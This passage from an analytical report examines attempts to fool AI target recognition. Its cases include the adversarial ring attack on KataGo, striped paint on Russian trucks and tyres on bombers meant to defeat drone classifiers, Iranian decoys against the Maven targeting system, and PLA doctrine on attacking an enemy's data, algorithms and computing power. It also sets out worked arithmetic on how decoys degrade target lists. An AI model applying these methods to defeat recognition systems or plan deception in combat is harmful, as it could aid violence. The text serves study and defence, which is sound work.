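The defences also suggest caution about patches. A model that has learned to recognise vehicles under one kind of net may still fail with another, even if a soldier would consider the nets nearly identical. This is an analogy, since the experiments did not involve nets, but several differently trained programs failed in the same way with rings.

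### What does not carry over

The experiments are better evidence that weaknesses exist than that an enemy would find them. Weaknesses are harder to find in war than in Go, which helps the predicting side. The original attacker needed a million games and could lose them without harm. An enemy that launched one raid a night would need over 2,700 years to make as many attempts, and would lose people doing it. The Go attacker could also query KataGo's network about any position, which an enemy normally can't do with a military model.

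KataGo's attackers also had the advantage of an opponent that did not change, which an enemy in war may not have. An army can replace its model without announcing it, and a method that worked last month may then fail, as the gift attack did after KataGo's update. The army can also use several sensors and have people check the results, while KataGo played without such help. Overlooking one launcher rarely decides a war the way losing one ring of stones decides a game of Go.

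Other differences between Go and war help the adversary. An enemy can hide or disguise its forces, while every stone in Go is visible and its color can't be disguised. The attacker in Go could only place a stone or pass, but an enemy can introduce new equipment or do something that the model's designers never considered. KataGo could also generate unlimited training games under the real rules, which no army can do for war.

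The adversary also benefits because armies get little feedback, whereas KataGo's developer could replay every lost game and see exactly where the mistake was. A weakness in a military prediction model, though much harder to find than one in a Go program, could therefore remain useful for longer.

These advantages and disadvantages depend heavily on whether the enemy has a model to practise on. Most of the effort in Go went into discovering the attack, which Pelrine could then learn from game records. An enemy with a captured model, or a similar public one, could search for attacks in private and try only the most promising ones in the field.

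But the Go programs had all learned the same game in much the same way, which probably made the attack easier to transfer. Even so, the results were uneven. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 66 per cent of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 256 visits, without having trained against it. An attacker trained against that KataGo won only 5 per cent against the program from the nine rounds. Military models that use different sensors and secret training data may have less in common with whatever an enemy can practise on.

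## What has happened to AI target recognition in Ukraine?

There is no public evidence that Russia has recovered a working recognition model from a crashed Ukrainian drone. In late May 2026, photographs began to circulate of Russian military trucks painted in black and white stripes, a disguise that doesn't require such a model.

### The drones and the trucks

That spring, Ukraine had expanded its "middle strike" campaign of drone attacks on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), a Lithuanian article that draws on The Telegraph, reports that mid-range attacks quadrupled between February and May. It also cites Tochnyi, a monitoring group that counted 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

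Press reports link the stripes mainly to the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs about $6,000. According to Lrytas, its software trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. The US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which the software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone dives on it without further help, so one person could supervise several drones. Some experts suggest the Hornet could also find and strike targets on its own. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that a human authorises every strike.

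The campaign also uses other drones. NDTV names two Ukrainian models, the FP-2 and the Behemoth, and Telegraf's *Сначала "ослепить" дроны* describes large drones that people control remotely over Starlink. It is unclear how often recognition software, rather than a person, spots the truck first.

Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces the earliest dated picture of a striped truck, from a social media post of 29 May. RFE/RL later pointed to a truck with black and white swirls as a sign that the patterns might already be evolving. But *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had shown both stripes and swirls on 1 June, three days after that post. Two units may instead have painted their trucks differently at about the same time.

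Outsiders have also inferred the paint's purpose, and Newdick writes only that it "appears designed" to confuse machine vision. The Brave1 spokesman said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that the Ukrainian side was "continuously adapting too", but he refused to give details. This suggests that Ukraine takes the camouflage seriously enough to respond, though he would have had reason to say the same if the paint were useless.

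### Why unfamiliar paint can defeat a classifier

A classifier is the part of a recognition model that decides what an object is. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a classifier learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. Dark green paint and the letter Z, which Russia uses to mark its vehicles, would be obvious cues in this war. Stripes hide the green and add sharp edges where the training pictures had none.

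Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, says the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning they no longer resemble the images the classifier was trained on. Here the enemy has caused distribution shift deliberately.

Whether stripes hide a truck from the software depends on the confidence threshold for reporting an object. In an invented example, the software reports anything it scores as at least 70 per cent likely to be a military truck. A plain green truck scores 90 and a striped one scores 55, so the drone flies past the striped one. Engineers could lower the threshold to 50, but the software would then also report every civilian lorry that scores between 50 and 70.

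De Cubber says it is important that military models don't generalise too freely, and that a model trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Civilians and soldiers share many of the roads where Ukraine hunts trucks, so a narrow definition of the target protects civilians, but it also makes the model easier to fool with paint.

Stripes across a whole truck should stay visible from much further away than the printed patches that failed in RAND's desert test. But RAND's researchers optimised their patches against a known model, while the Russians may have chosen their stripes without testing them on any model.

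Humphreys expects any particular paint pattern to work only briefly. Engineers would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles. The Russians could then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. If so, the Russians have the easier task, since painting a truck takes much less work than collecting and labelling thousands of pictures.

Developers could reduce that advantage in two ways. Newdick points out that they can train models in a digital environment, so they may not have to wait for footage of thousands of real striped trucks. They could also train a drone to look for the stripes, which would identify a truck as Russian because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

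Newdick is unsure how well this would work if the patterns kept changing. A detector trained on zebra stripes could miss swirls, much as KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack.

### Thermal cameras and human operators

Paint mainly affects cameras that record visible light. Thermal cameras record heat, and stripes don't change how much heat a truck's engine gives off. Fast Company (2026) concludes that the stripes are useless against thermal sensors. Newdick is more cautious, saying that infrared sensors may have no trouble with them, especially at longer wavelengths. Comments to France 24 in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) raise two complications: how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and whether the paint itself reduces the heat a truck gives off.

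The other objection is that people can see a striped truck more easily than a green one. How much this matters depends on the stage of the attack. Newdick thinks the paint is meant for the search, when software scans the video for possible targets. A striped truck may go unnoticed if an operator supervises several drones and looks closely only when the software flags something, but the stripes make the truck easier to spot for an operator who watches the video continuously.

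Once the operator has selected a truck, the software has to follow it from frame to frame. This is usually easier than identifying it, and the stripes' high contrast may even help. Newdick's explanation is more plausible than the one in the 29 May post, which said the stripes were reportedly meant to disrupt the Hornet's guidance in this final phase.

Remote operators still fly the drones, according to *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026), a note from Humphreys's UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory. The laboratory expects AI to take over more of the work as drones multiply, and tactics like the stripes to become common as a result. Paint that has little effect while people watch the video could be more effective when AI replaces them.

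### Tyres on aircraft

Russia had already tried a similar trick from about August 2023, when it began covering parked bombers and strike aircraft with old tyres. A satellite picture from 28 August shows a Tu-95MS bomber at the Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. Newdick's outlet, The War Zone, suggested at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare their camera image with a stored one. The tyres break up the aircraft's distinctive outline from above. If a missile fails to recognise the aircraft in the last seconds of flight, there may be no operator to correct the mistake.

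Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" at a Center for Strategic and International Studies panel on AI in September 2024. She said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". According to Newdick, she also said that programmers could spend far too much time on such problems and gain very little once a new pattern appeared.

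Moore was talking about computer vision models in general, and neither Newdick nor Fast Company quotes her as mentioning a test, an error rate or a missile that missed. Libertad Digital goes further than she did, presenting her remarks as confirmation that the tyres confused Ukrainian cruise missiles.

Russia also painted its warships in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. Fast Company reports that software tested on radar images identified camouflaged Russian warships in the port of Novorossiysk with over 90 per cent accuracy. It gives no figure for unpainted ships, but radar maps a ship's physical structure, so paint should make little difference.

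### Has the paint saved any trucks?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the paint's effect on strikes, and Newdick wrote in June that its effectiveness remained to be seen. Plenty of statistics on Ukrainian strikes exist, but they group the strikes by other factors, such as region or distance from the front. ACLED, an organisation that tracks armed conflicts, counts attacks on Russian logistics by region, with 122 in Crimea and 118 in Zaporizhzhia. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, groups his units' strikes by distance. *USF birds hit over 53 thousand targets in July* (2026) reports that they hit 53,755 targets that month, about 95 per cent of them close to the front line, at an average distance of 3.7 kilometres. Only 2,415 were deeper in occupied territory, where the mid-range drones operate.

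Even a count of striped wrecks would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tenth of the trucks have stripes, and observers record 130 strikes in a month. About 13 of those strikes should hit striped trucks if the paint has no effect, and about 7 if it halves the risk. But even if the paint has no effect, the count would be 7 or fewer about 5 per cent of the time by chance. The comparison also requires knowing how many trucks have stripes and whether they use the same roads as the others.

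Public data also leave out most of the paint's successes. A strike usually leaves a wreck or a video, but a truck that the software fails to detect keeps driving. Ukraine could get a better answer by running its models on stored video of painted and unpainted trucks. It would have little reason to publish the results, since Russia could learn from them which patterns to use.

The stripes resemble the "dazzle" paint on First World War ships, which people are still arguing about although they have records from the whole war. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917. It wasn't meant to hide a ship. Its purpose was to make a submarine commander misjudge the ship's course and distance, so that his torpedo would miss or hit a less vital part. Fast Company gives these figures from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918:

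| | Dazzle-painted ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| **Sailings on which a submarine attacked** | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| **Torpedoed ships that sank** | 43% | 54% |
| **Torpedoed ships hit amidships** | 41% | 52% |

Submarines attacked painted ships more often, but painted ships that were hit were less likely to sink. If torpedoes hit the same share of attacked ships in both groups, painted ships would have sunk slightly more often per sailing, since multiplying the first two rows gives 0.63 for painted ships and 0.60 for the others. But dazzle was supposed to make torpedoes miss, and Fast Company doesn't give the share that did.

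The American data are weaker evidence, although Fast Company finds a "cleaner signal" in them. Between March and November 1918, 78 unpainted American merchant ships of more than 2,500 tons sank, compared with 18 painted ones. This comparison doesn't account for how many ships of each kind were at sea. If unpainted ships made 4.3 times as many voyages as painted ones, the risk per voyage was the same. The painted ships may also have differed in speed, size or route.

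Even if the naval evidence were clearer, it would have little bearing on AI, because a submarine commander knew that his target was a ship and had to estimate where it was going, while a drone's software first has to determine whether an object is a truck.

### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counter-offensive near Lyman in the north of the Donetsk region, was a much larger deception, intended to distort Russian commanders' whole picture of one part of the front. It reportedly began in May 2026, but Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky, the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, acknowledged it only on 15 September, according to Mihaely in *Ukraine*. By mid-October, Ukrainian forces had retaken 277 square kilometres and 16 villages, The Kyiv Independent reported in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (2026).

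Drones have made it very dangerous to gather troops for an attack. Eunews' *The drone battlefield is reshaping combined arms* (2026) reports that in July, Ukrainian forces detected a Russian build-up 70 to 120 kilometres from the front. They reportedly destroyed more than 60 vehicles before the assault reached their lines. Ukraine's Third Corps faced the same danger, so it had to limit what the Russians could see before it could attack in strength.

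Telegraf, summarising a discussion between editors of The Economist, says that the Ukrainians spent months locating Russian drone launch sites, operators and supply routes, then attacked supply hubs, headquarters and operators. The Straits Times' *Operation Vivaldi*, a Reuters report from November, adds that air-defence units shot down some Russian reconnaissance drones and jamming disabled others. A first assault drew Russian defenders to one part of the front while other units prepared the main attack elsewhere. ТСН's *Операція «Вівальді» спричинила «бунт» серед російських воєнкорів* says the feint was towards Zelena Dolyna and the real objective was the village of Nove.

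Infantry advanced in small groups and varied their routes and timing. Some moved at night under blankets that block body heat. One battalion commander told The Kyiv Independent that drones still spotted his soldiers 30 to 40 per cent of the time.

OBOZ.UA's *«Заставили поверить в блеф»* reports that the corps also claims to have used a double bluff, making the false direction look real and the real one look false. Biletsky had talked publicly about deceiving the Russians in an earlier operation, so they expected a trick. The corps says it showed them one where they were looking for it. A team that includes a data engineer and analysts works out each day what the enemy is likely to believe.

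The evidence for these claims is uneven. Open-source analysts mapped the territorial gains, but Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian accounts of the fighting and noted that Kyiv had promoted the operation with a sleek media campaign. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, saw Ukrainian armour reach Russian positions without facing effective drone attacks, and took this as a sign that the Ukrainians may have suppressed Russian drones. This supports the claim of blinding but not the double bluff. Only Russian planning records or testimony could show whether the double bluff changed a decision. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Reuters that this part of the front had fewer drones than some others, so the method might work less well elsewhere.

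Russian dishonesty may explain some of the success. 24 Канал's *"Засліпили" російську розвідку* cites the corps as saying that Russian troops without reconnaissance drones reported holding positions the Ukrainians had already taken. Russian military bloggers instead blamed commanders who lied to their superiors to look successful. Both explanations can be true, because officers can lie more easily when headquarters has no video to check their reports against.

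None of these accounts names a Russian AI system that the operation deceived. Новини.LIVE's *Заявления Билецкого помогли скрыть замысел операции "Вивальди"* describes the people who expected a bluff as Russian analysts and doesn't mention software. Vivaldi is therefore evidence about deceiving a surveillance network and the people who interpret its information. It would matter to a prediction model that depends on the same information. In Kott and Milks's formula, the feint counts as deception $D$, while shooting down drones damages the sensors and observers $R$.

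AI has a documented role in false Russian reporting, though not specifically in Vivaldi. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* describes commanders punishing subordinates who used AI-altered footage to cover up poor performance. The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Are Caught Faking Victories* reports that the institute found 35 videos from Russian units and pro-war bloggers that appeared to be AI-generated or altered. It also cites a person familiar with Putin's thinking, who told the Financial Times that exaggerated reports lead to orders based on positions Russian troops no longer hold. A model that used those reports to estimate the two armies' positions would also get them wrong.

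## Did Iran's dispersal and decoys defeat AI-assisted targeting in 2026?

Iran's missile force came through the American and Israeli bombing of 2026 in much better shape than the Pentagon claimed, but the public evidence doesn't show that Iran's methods fooled an AI model. Iran had changed not only how its forces looked, as with the striped trucks in Ukraine, but also how it commanded, stored and moved them.

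The war began on 28 February 2026, and major fighting lasted 38 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. According to Dovhaniuk's *Bloomberg*, a summary for the Ukrainian news site Babel, the two governments signed a memorandum in June to stop fighting for 60 days, exchanged strikes again on 8 July, and have done so repeatedly since.

### The campaign and Maven's part in it

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI, according to a Washington Post report cited in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reports more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, which averages about 340 a day.

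Klare reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven, its decision-support system, to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven also determined which American unit was best placed to strike each target. According to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, the system's models classify objects and give each possible detection a confidence score. An officer then authorises a strike or passes the proposal up for approval.

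Officials do not appear to have said how many of the 13,000 targets the models found. Many were probably on file long before the war. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that CENTCOM keeps a list of fixed targets that analysts have compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the targets (about 31 per cent) were "dynamic", according to an official account published by Joint Base San Antonio. Dynamic targets appear once aircraft are already in the air. Recognition models probably mattered most for these targets, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, fires and drives back.

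### How Iran prepared

Iran's leaders changed their command system after June 2025, when Israel, joined by the United States, fought a 12-day war against Iran. *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report in The Spokesman-Review, describes the changes, drawing on Western military intelligence. Under a strategy called "mosaic" defence, Iran moved decisions down to the provinces and gave military commanders more independence. It also set up new decision-making bodies and planned who would replace senior commanders if they died.

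The first attacks killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 other senior officials. Western intelligence judged that the planned successions had kept disruption to the military command small and that the regime remained stable, although the killings had harmed its ability to make political decisions.

A change like this can make a correct prediction less valuable. If one headquarters gives firing orders to 20 missile units, destroying it stops all 20 from firing, at least for a while, but it stops none of them if each unit's commander may fire without orders. Software may locate the building correctly in both cases and still rank it as a top target because headquarters used to matter more. Goldfarb and Lindsay meant this kind of response when they wrote that an adversary would try to change the problem. Nothing public shows how Maven ranked Iranian headquarters, so this is only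 one way the reorganisation could have made its advice less valuable.

Iran also spread its launchers and drone facilities across the country and kept moving launchers between sites. It hid launchers in bunkers and caves and used them sparingly, according to The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026). Crews could return some damaged launchers to service within hours, according to i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes*, which summarises a New York Times report. Analysts also believed that many of the sites the United States had bombed contained dummy installations. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* reports that American officials did not know how many of the launchers they had destroyed were real. These three accounts seem to draw on the same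 American intelligence, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

None of them presents the preparations as a response to AI. Iran had just lived through one air campaign and expected another. Like the raider who changes roads after a failed raid, it could adapt by learning from the first campaign what bombs had hit and what had survived, without knowing whether software, an analyst or a spy had found the targets.

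### Competing damage assessments

The most confident claims date from 8 April. According to the Department of War (the Pentagon), Caine said US forces had struck more than 450 ballistic missile storage facilities and 800 drone stores, and that "all of these systems are gone". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Iran could no longer build missiles or launchers. In the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), Caine says the military achieved its objectives, which included destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities.

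Some evidence supports a milder version of this. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire*, published by the American think tank the Hudson Institute, shows that Iranian launches fell sharply in the first four days. She cites CENTCOM as saying they had fallen by more than 90 per cent by 25 March.

Intelligence agencies were much less optimistic about what Iran had left. In May, officials leaked classified assessments to The New York Times showing that Iran retained substantial missile capabilities (republished in The Irish Times as *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*). In November, Bloomberg obtained a Western estimate that Iran was producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month (summarised in The Times of Israel, *Iran producing up to 50 ballistic missiles a month*), and The Wall Street Journal obtained an American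 estimate that Iran had up to 2,500 missiles (reported in Hindustan Times, *Iran has up to 2,500 missiles despite US-Israel strikes*).

| Date in 2026 | Whose assessment | What it says | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | CENTCOM | Missile and drone launches down by over 90% | Heinrichs |
| By early April | CNN, citing US intelligence | About half of launchers left | Daily News Egypt |
| 8 April | Pentagon | Over 450 missile storage facilities struck, "all" gone | Department of War |
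| Mid-April | US Defense Intelligence Agency | "Thousands" of missiles and attack drones left | The Spokesman-Review |
| Early May | Leaked US assessments | About 70% of mobile launchers and 70% of missiles left; 30 of 33 sites on the Strait of Hormuz accessible again | The Irish Times |
| 11 November | Western intelligence | At least 1,700 ballistic missiles left, up to 50 built each month | The Times of Israel |
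| 15 November | US intelligence | 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left | Hindustan Times |

Some of these statements can be true together because they measure different things. A bomb can strike a storage facility without destroying the missiles inside. According to the May assessments, Iran had also regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities, but that figure includes sites that were only partly working. A fall in launches could mean that launchers were wrecked or stuck behind rubble, or that Iran was saving its missiles. Hegseth's claim that Iran could no longer build missiles is still hard to reconcile with 50 new ones a month, even if, as American officials say, Iran assembles them largely from parts stored before the war.

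The administration rejected the May assessments. A White House spokesperson said that anyone who believed Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or a mouthpiece for the Revolutionary Guard, and the Pentagon's spokesman attacked the press coverage. Neither offered a competing number. The officials who leaked the assessments may have had their own motives, but the later estimates came from different governments and are closer to the May assessments than to the claims of 8 April.

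The intelligence figures have a problem too, because they don't add up. Israel estimated that Iran had close to 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, and Bloomberg's analyst counted at least 1,850 fired by mid-April. That would leave about 650, even if bombs had destroyed none. Yet the May assessments say that 70 per cent of the pre-war stockpile remained. Let $S$ be the number of missiles at the start, and ignore the few that Iran can have built in those weeks. If bombs destroyed none,

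$$S - 1{,}850 = 0.7\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \approx 6{,}170.$$

If bombs destroyed any missiles, $S$ must have been larger still. So either Iran started with more than twice as many missiles as Israel thought, or the 70 per cent figure is too high, or the agencies were counting different things. The stockpile in the May assessments includes cruise missiles, for instance, though these reportedly make up a smaller part of it.

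The November figures have the same gap. Iran had fired at least 2,200 ballistic missiles by then, which would leave at most 300 of the original 2,500. Even if it had kept building about 100 a month, its prewar rate, it would have added only about 850, bringing the total to 1,150 at most, well short of 1,700.

World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026) reports that American agencies have low confidence in their November estimate of Iran's ballistic missile arsenal. They can't tell how many missiles are ready to fire, how many are in storage and how many Iran could still dig out. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, told The Wall Street Journal that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". Without a reliable count of the missiles Iran had when the war began, nobody outside Iran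 can say how many the bombing destroyed.

### What decoys do to a target list

Decoys can spoil both a list of targets and the count of what an air force has destroyed. In an invented example, Iran has 100 real launchers and 300 decoys. A model detects 90 per cent of the real launchers and mistakes 60 per cent of the decoys for real ones. It flags

$$100\times 0.9 + 300\times 0.6 = 90 + 180 = 270$$

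objects, and only a third of them are real. Without the decoys, the same model would flag 90 objects, all of them real. The decoys have not made it any worse at finding launchers. They have made its reports less trustworthy.

Engineers would gain little by making the model more sensitive. If it found all 100 launchers, it would flag 280 objects, of which 36 per cent would be real launchers. Training it to reject decoys would help much more. If it misidentified only 10 per cent of decoys as launchers, it would flag 120 objects, of which 75 per cent would be real. But Iran could undo this improvement by increasing its decoys to 1,800, which would bring the share of real launchers back down to a third.

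Suppose that the air force has only enough bombs for 90 of the 270 objects and can't tell which are real. On average, it destroys 30 launchers and 60 decoys, but it reports 90 launchers destroyed. If its commanders knew that Iran had started with 100, they would conclude that 10 were left, when there were still 70.

An air force that bombed all 270 objects would at least notice a discrepancy, because its count of destroyed launchers would far exceed the number Iran was thought to own. That check works only if the prewar estimate was good, and American officials conceded that theirs was imprecise, particularly for launchers in caves and bunkers.

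The 70 surviving launchers happen to match the share in the May assessments, but the same number could survive without decoys. Suppose instead that Iran has no decoys and keeps 60 of its 100 launchers in tunnels. The model finds every launcher. Bombs destroy 30 of the 40 in the open, and the other 10 drive off before the aircraft arrive. Bombs also bury the tunnel entrances, but Iran digs all 60 launchers out. Iran again has 70 launchers left, even though the model made no mistakes. A survival rate therefore can't show whether recognition failed.

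### What caused the shortfall?

The evidence is strongest for bunkers. Officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy every underground site and the missiles inside. It wanted to keep some for possible wars with North Korea and China, so it used them sparingly and tried to seal many of the entrances instead, with mixed results. Mediaite's *Satellite Imagery Shows Iran's Speedy Recovery After US Strikes* reports that CNN examined satellite pictures of 18 underground missile sites and found that Iran had used bulldozers and dump trucks to reopen 50 of 69 blocked entrances.

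The Americans knew where the entrances were and hit them, so this part of the shortfall has little to do with recognition. A more accurate model would not have made the bombs penetrate deeper, although with software that detected bulldozers, commanders might have learned sooner that a site was reopening.

A general shortage of munitions is a weaker explanation. The United States used about 1,100 long-range stealth cruise missiles, close to the number it had left, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year. But Caine told Congress in May that the military had enough munitions for its tasks, and Bloomberg reported in November that large stocks of guided bombs and cruise missiles remained, though at the expense of other regions. The shortage of bunker-busters is easier to connect to missiles that survived underground.

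Fast repair made the damage from each strike temporary. It could also have misled Maven, which can use damage reports to produce the next target list. If a report lists a launcher as destroyed but a crew has it working again by evening, the next list may leave it out. It is not known whether this happened.

Dispersal probably saved some launchers in the open because they left before aircraft arrived. Western intelligence considered their constant movement an obstacle to destroying them quickly. But during the April ceasefire, Hegseth told Iran's leaders that "we know what military assets you are moving" and where. If that was true, moving launchers protected them less than Iran hoped, but tracking a launcher during a ceasefire is easier than hitting it minutes before it fires.

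The decoys' contribution is the hardest part to judge. American intelligence officials thought the decoys had attracted many strikes, but no public estimate gives how many decoys there were or what share of the bombs hit them. The reports are better evidence that decoys confused the count of destroyed launchers than that they saved a particular number of real ones.

By July, the CENTCOM commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had told Washington that his list of targets in Iran was "mostly exhausted", according to sources cited by Axios and reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Yet Iran kept firing missiles. If both are true, most of the remaining targets must have been ones that the United States had not found, could not reach or had wrongly counted as destroyed. The evidence on tunnels makes it likely that many were out of reach, but it doesn't rule out the other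 two explanations.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, has another explanation for the disappointing outcome. He told O'Connor that the targeting systems produce as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether striking them faster leads to victory. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, this would be a failure of judgment rather than prediction, and it could have occurred even if every target on the list had been real.

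### Was a model fooled?

No public source identifies a case in which Iran fooled an AI model. The reports on decoys describe uncertainty among officials and intelligence agencies, who rely on cameras, other sensors and human analysts as well as software. The reports don't distinguish software errors from sensor or analyst errors.

That separation would be difficult even with full access to the records. If a dummy has the same shape and heat as a launcher, the camera may record nothing that distinguishes them. In that case, the model and an analyst would both be wrong for the same reason. Attributing the error to the model in particular would require a dummy that the model classified as a launcher but a trained person would have rejected from the same picture.

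The most vivid stories about decoys are the least reliable. On 4 March, the Israeli military published a video of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter. Social media users guessed that it was a decoy, according to SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, but no official has confirmed this. Two days later, a Facebook page misled people with a picture that supposedly showed an American strike on fighter jets Iran had painted on an airfield. Islam's fact-check for Dismislab, *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, reports that someone made the picture with Google's AI tools. The picture is therefore not evidence that decoys fooled American targeting.

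O'Connor reports that former officials think the AI systems largely performed their tasks as programmed. Decoys could still have worked, because a model that labels a convincing dummy as a launcher is also performing as programmed. It has learned to apply that label to anything that looks enough like the launchers in its training images.

### The Minab school

In the best-known targeting failure of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. The failure did not involve Iranian deception. O'Connor says 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, and other counts go up to 175. American officials have told several news organisations that US forces were responsible.

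The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base but had been separate from it since 2016, according to Vision of Humanity. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Albergotti's sources say that the compound probably came from the old list of fixed targets, and that analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance in satellite pictures. Computer vision could have compared old pictures with new ones, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for this. On Albergotti's account, this was a human error that AI might have prevented.

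Klare's account gives AI a larger possible role. He reports that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment was that the maps were out of date and the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. He also cites officials who told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. All three accounts mention the use of outdated information. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings.

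The data was out of date, which can mislead a person or a model even when no enemy is trying to deceive them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. At Minab, outsiders could check within days because the dead were civilians and the school was in public records. A strike on a launcher in a remote valley gets no such scrutiny, and if the launcher was a plywood decoy, Iran has good reason not to reveal it.

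## How do armed forces plan to deceive an opponent's AI?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) openly discusses deceiving an opponent's AI as a task in its own right. Officers and analysts in Australia, Taiwan, the United States and NATO have also written about it, though mostly in a personal capacity. No public evidence shows that Iran designed its decoys to fool software.

### China's three targets

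On 20 May 2025, the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article on "counter-AI operations" by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, summarise it as a call to prepare for opponents such as the United States, which will rely heavily on AI. Singer and Graham, who appear to be describing the same article, report that it divides an opponent's AI into three targets:

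| Target | Line of effort | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Decoys, false signatures, corrupted examples | Make models misidentify what sensors record, or learn something false |
| **Algorithms** | Inputs and situations that models handle badly | Cause wrong conclusions or fruitless searches |
| **Computing power** | Strikes on data centres and links, or floods of electromagnetic noise | Delay the models' output or stop it |

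PLA Daily considered attacking all three at once the most reliable approach. One likely reason is that the attacks support each other. An army that suspects a decoy can check it with a second sensor only if it has working links and enough computing power to process the extra data.

The line of effort against algorithms is the most relevant to forecasting. According to Singer and Graham, Chinese analysts urge planners to manoeuvre in unexpected ways, so that the patterns that enemy models learned in training no longer hold. The raider in the road game did the same by changing roads. Attacks on computing power, such as the Iranian drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf in 2026, require no knowledge of any model.

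In February 2020, PLA Daily (2020) argued that the PLA should build advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. According to the article, earlier warfare had a human in the loop but AI warfare has data in the loop, so the two sides will compete first for control of data. Five years later, the newspaper described the enemy's data, computing power and algorithms as targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument predicts this change, because an enemy has reason to attack whatever makes an army strong.

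It is harder to tell how far such articles represent policy. PLA Daily is an official newspaper, but the February 2020 article appeared on a page for debate called "Military Forum". The newspaper also publishes so many military theory articles that any one of them is weak evidence of what the PLA has decided. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) drew on about 370 from 2023 alone.

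PLA Daily has recommended "anti-AI" strategies more than once, which is better evidence of the PLA's plans than a single article. Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, told the South China Morning Post that the PLA had been "moving swiftly in the direction of anti-AI tactics" (*How China's military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields*, 2025). In April 2026, Liu reported in the South China Morning Post that PLA Daily had again recommended such strategies, this time to disrupt an opponent's kill chains, the steps from finding a target to destroying it.

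Singer and Graham report that a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so that its pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage that works against cameras, radar and heat sensors. These products would help with the attack on data, but neither the drills nor the advertisements show how a foreign model would respond to them.

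### The Zhurihe exercise

Singer and Graham describe a night exercise that illustrates Chinese counter-AI methods, held at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force set out decoy guns and what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. The Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting took them for real, so when Blue fired, it only seemed to destroy Red's artillery. When Blue started to move its guns to avoid return fire, exercise control called a halt and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units.

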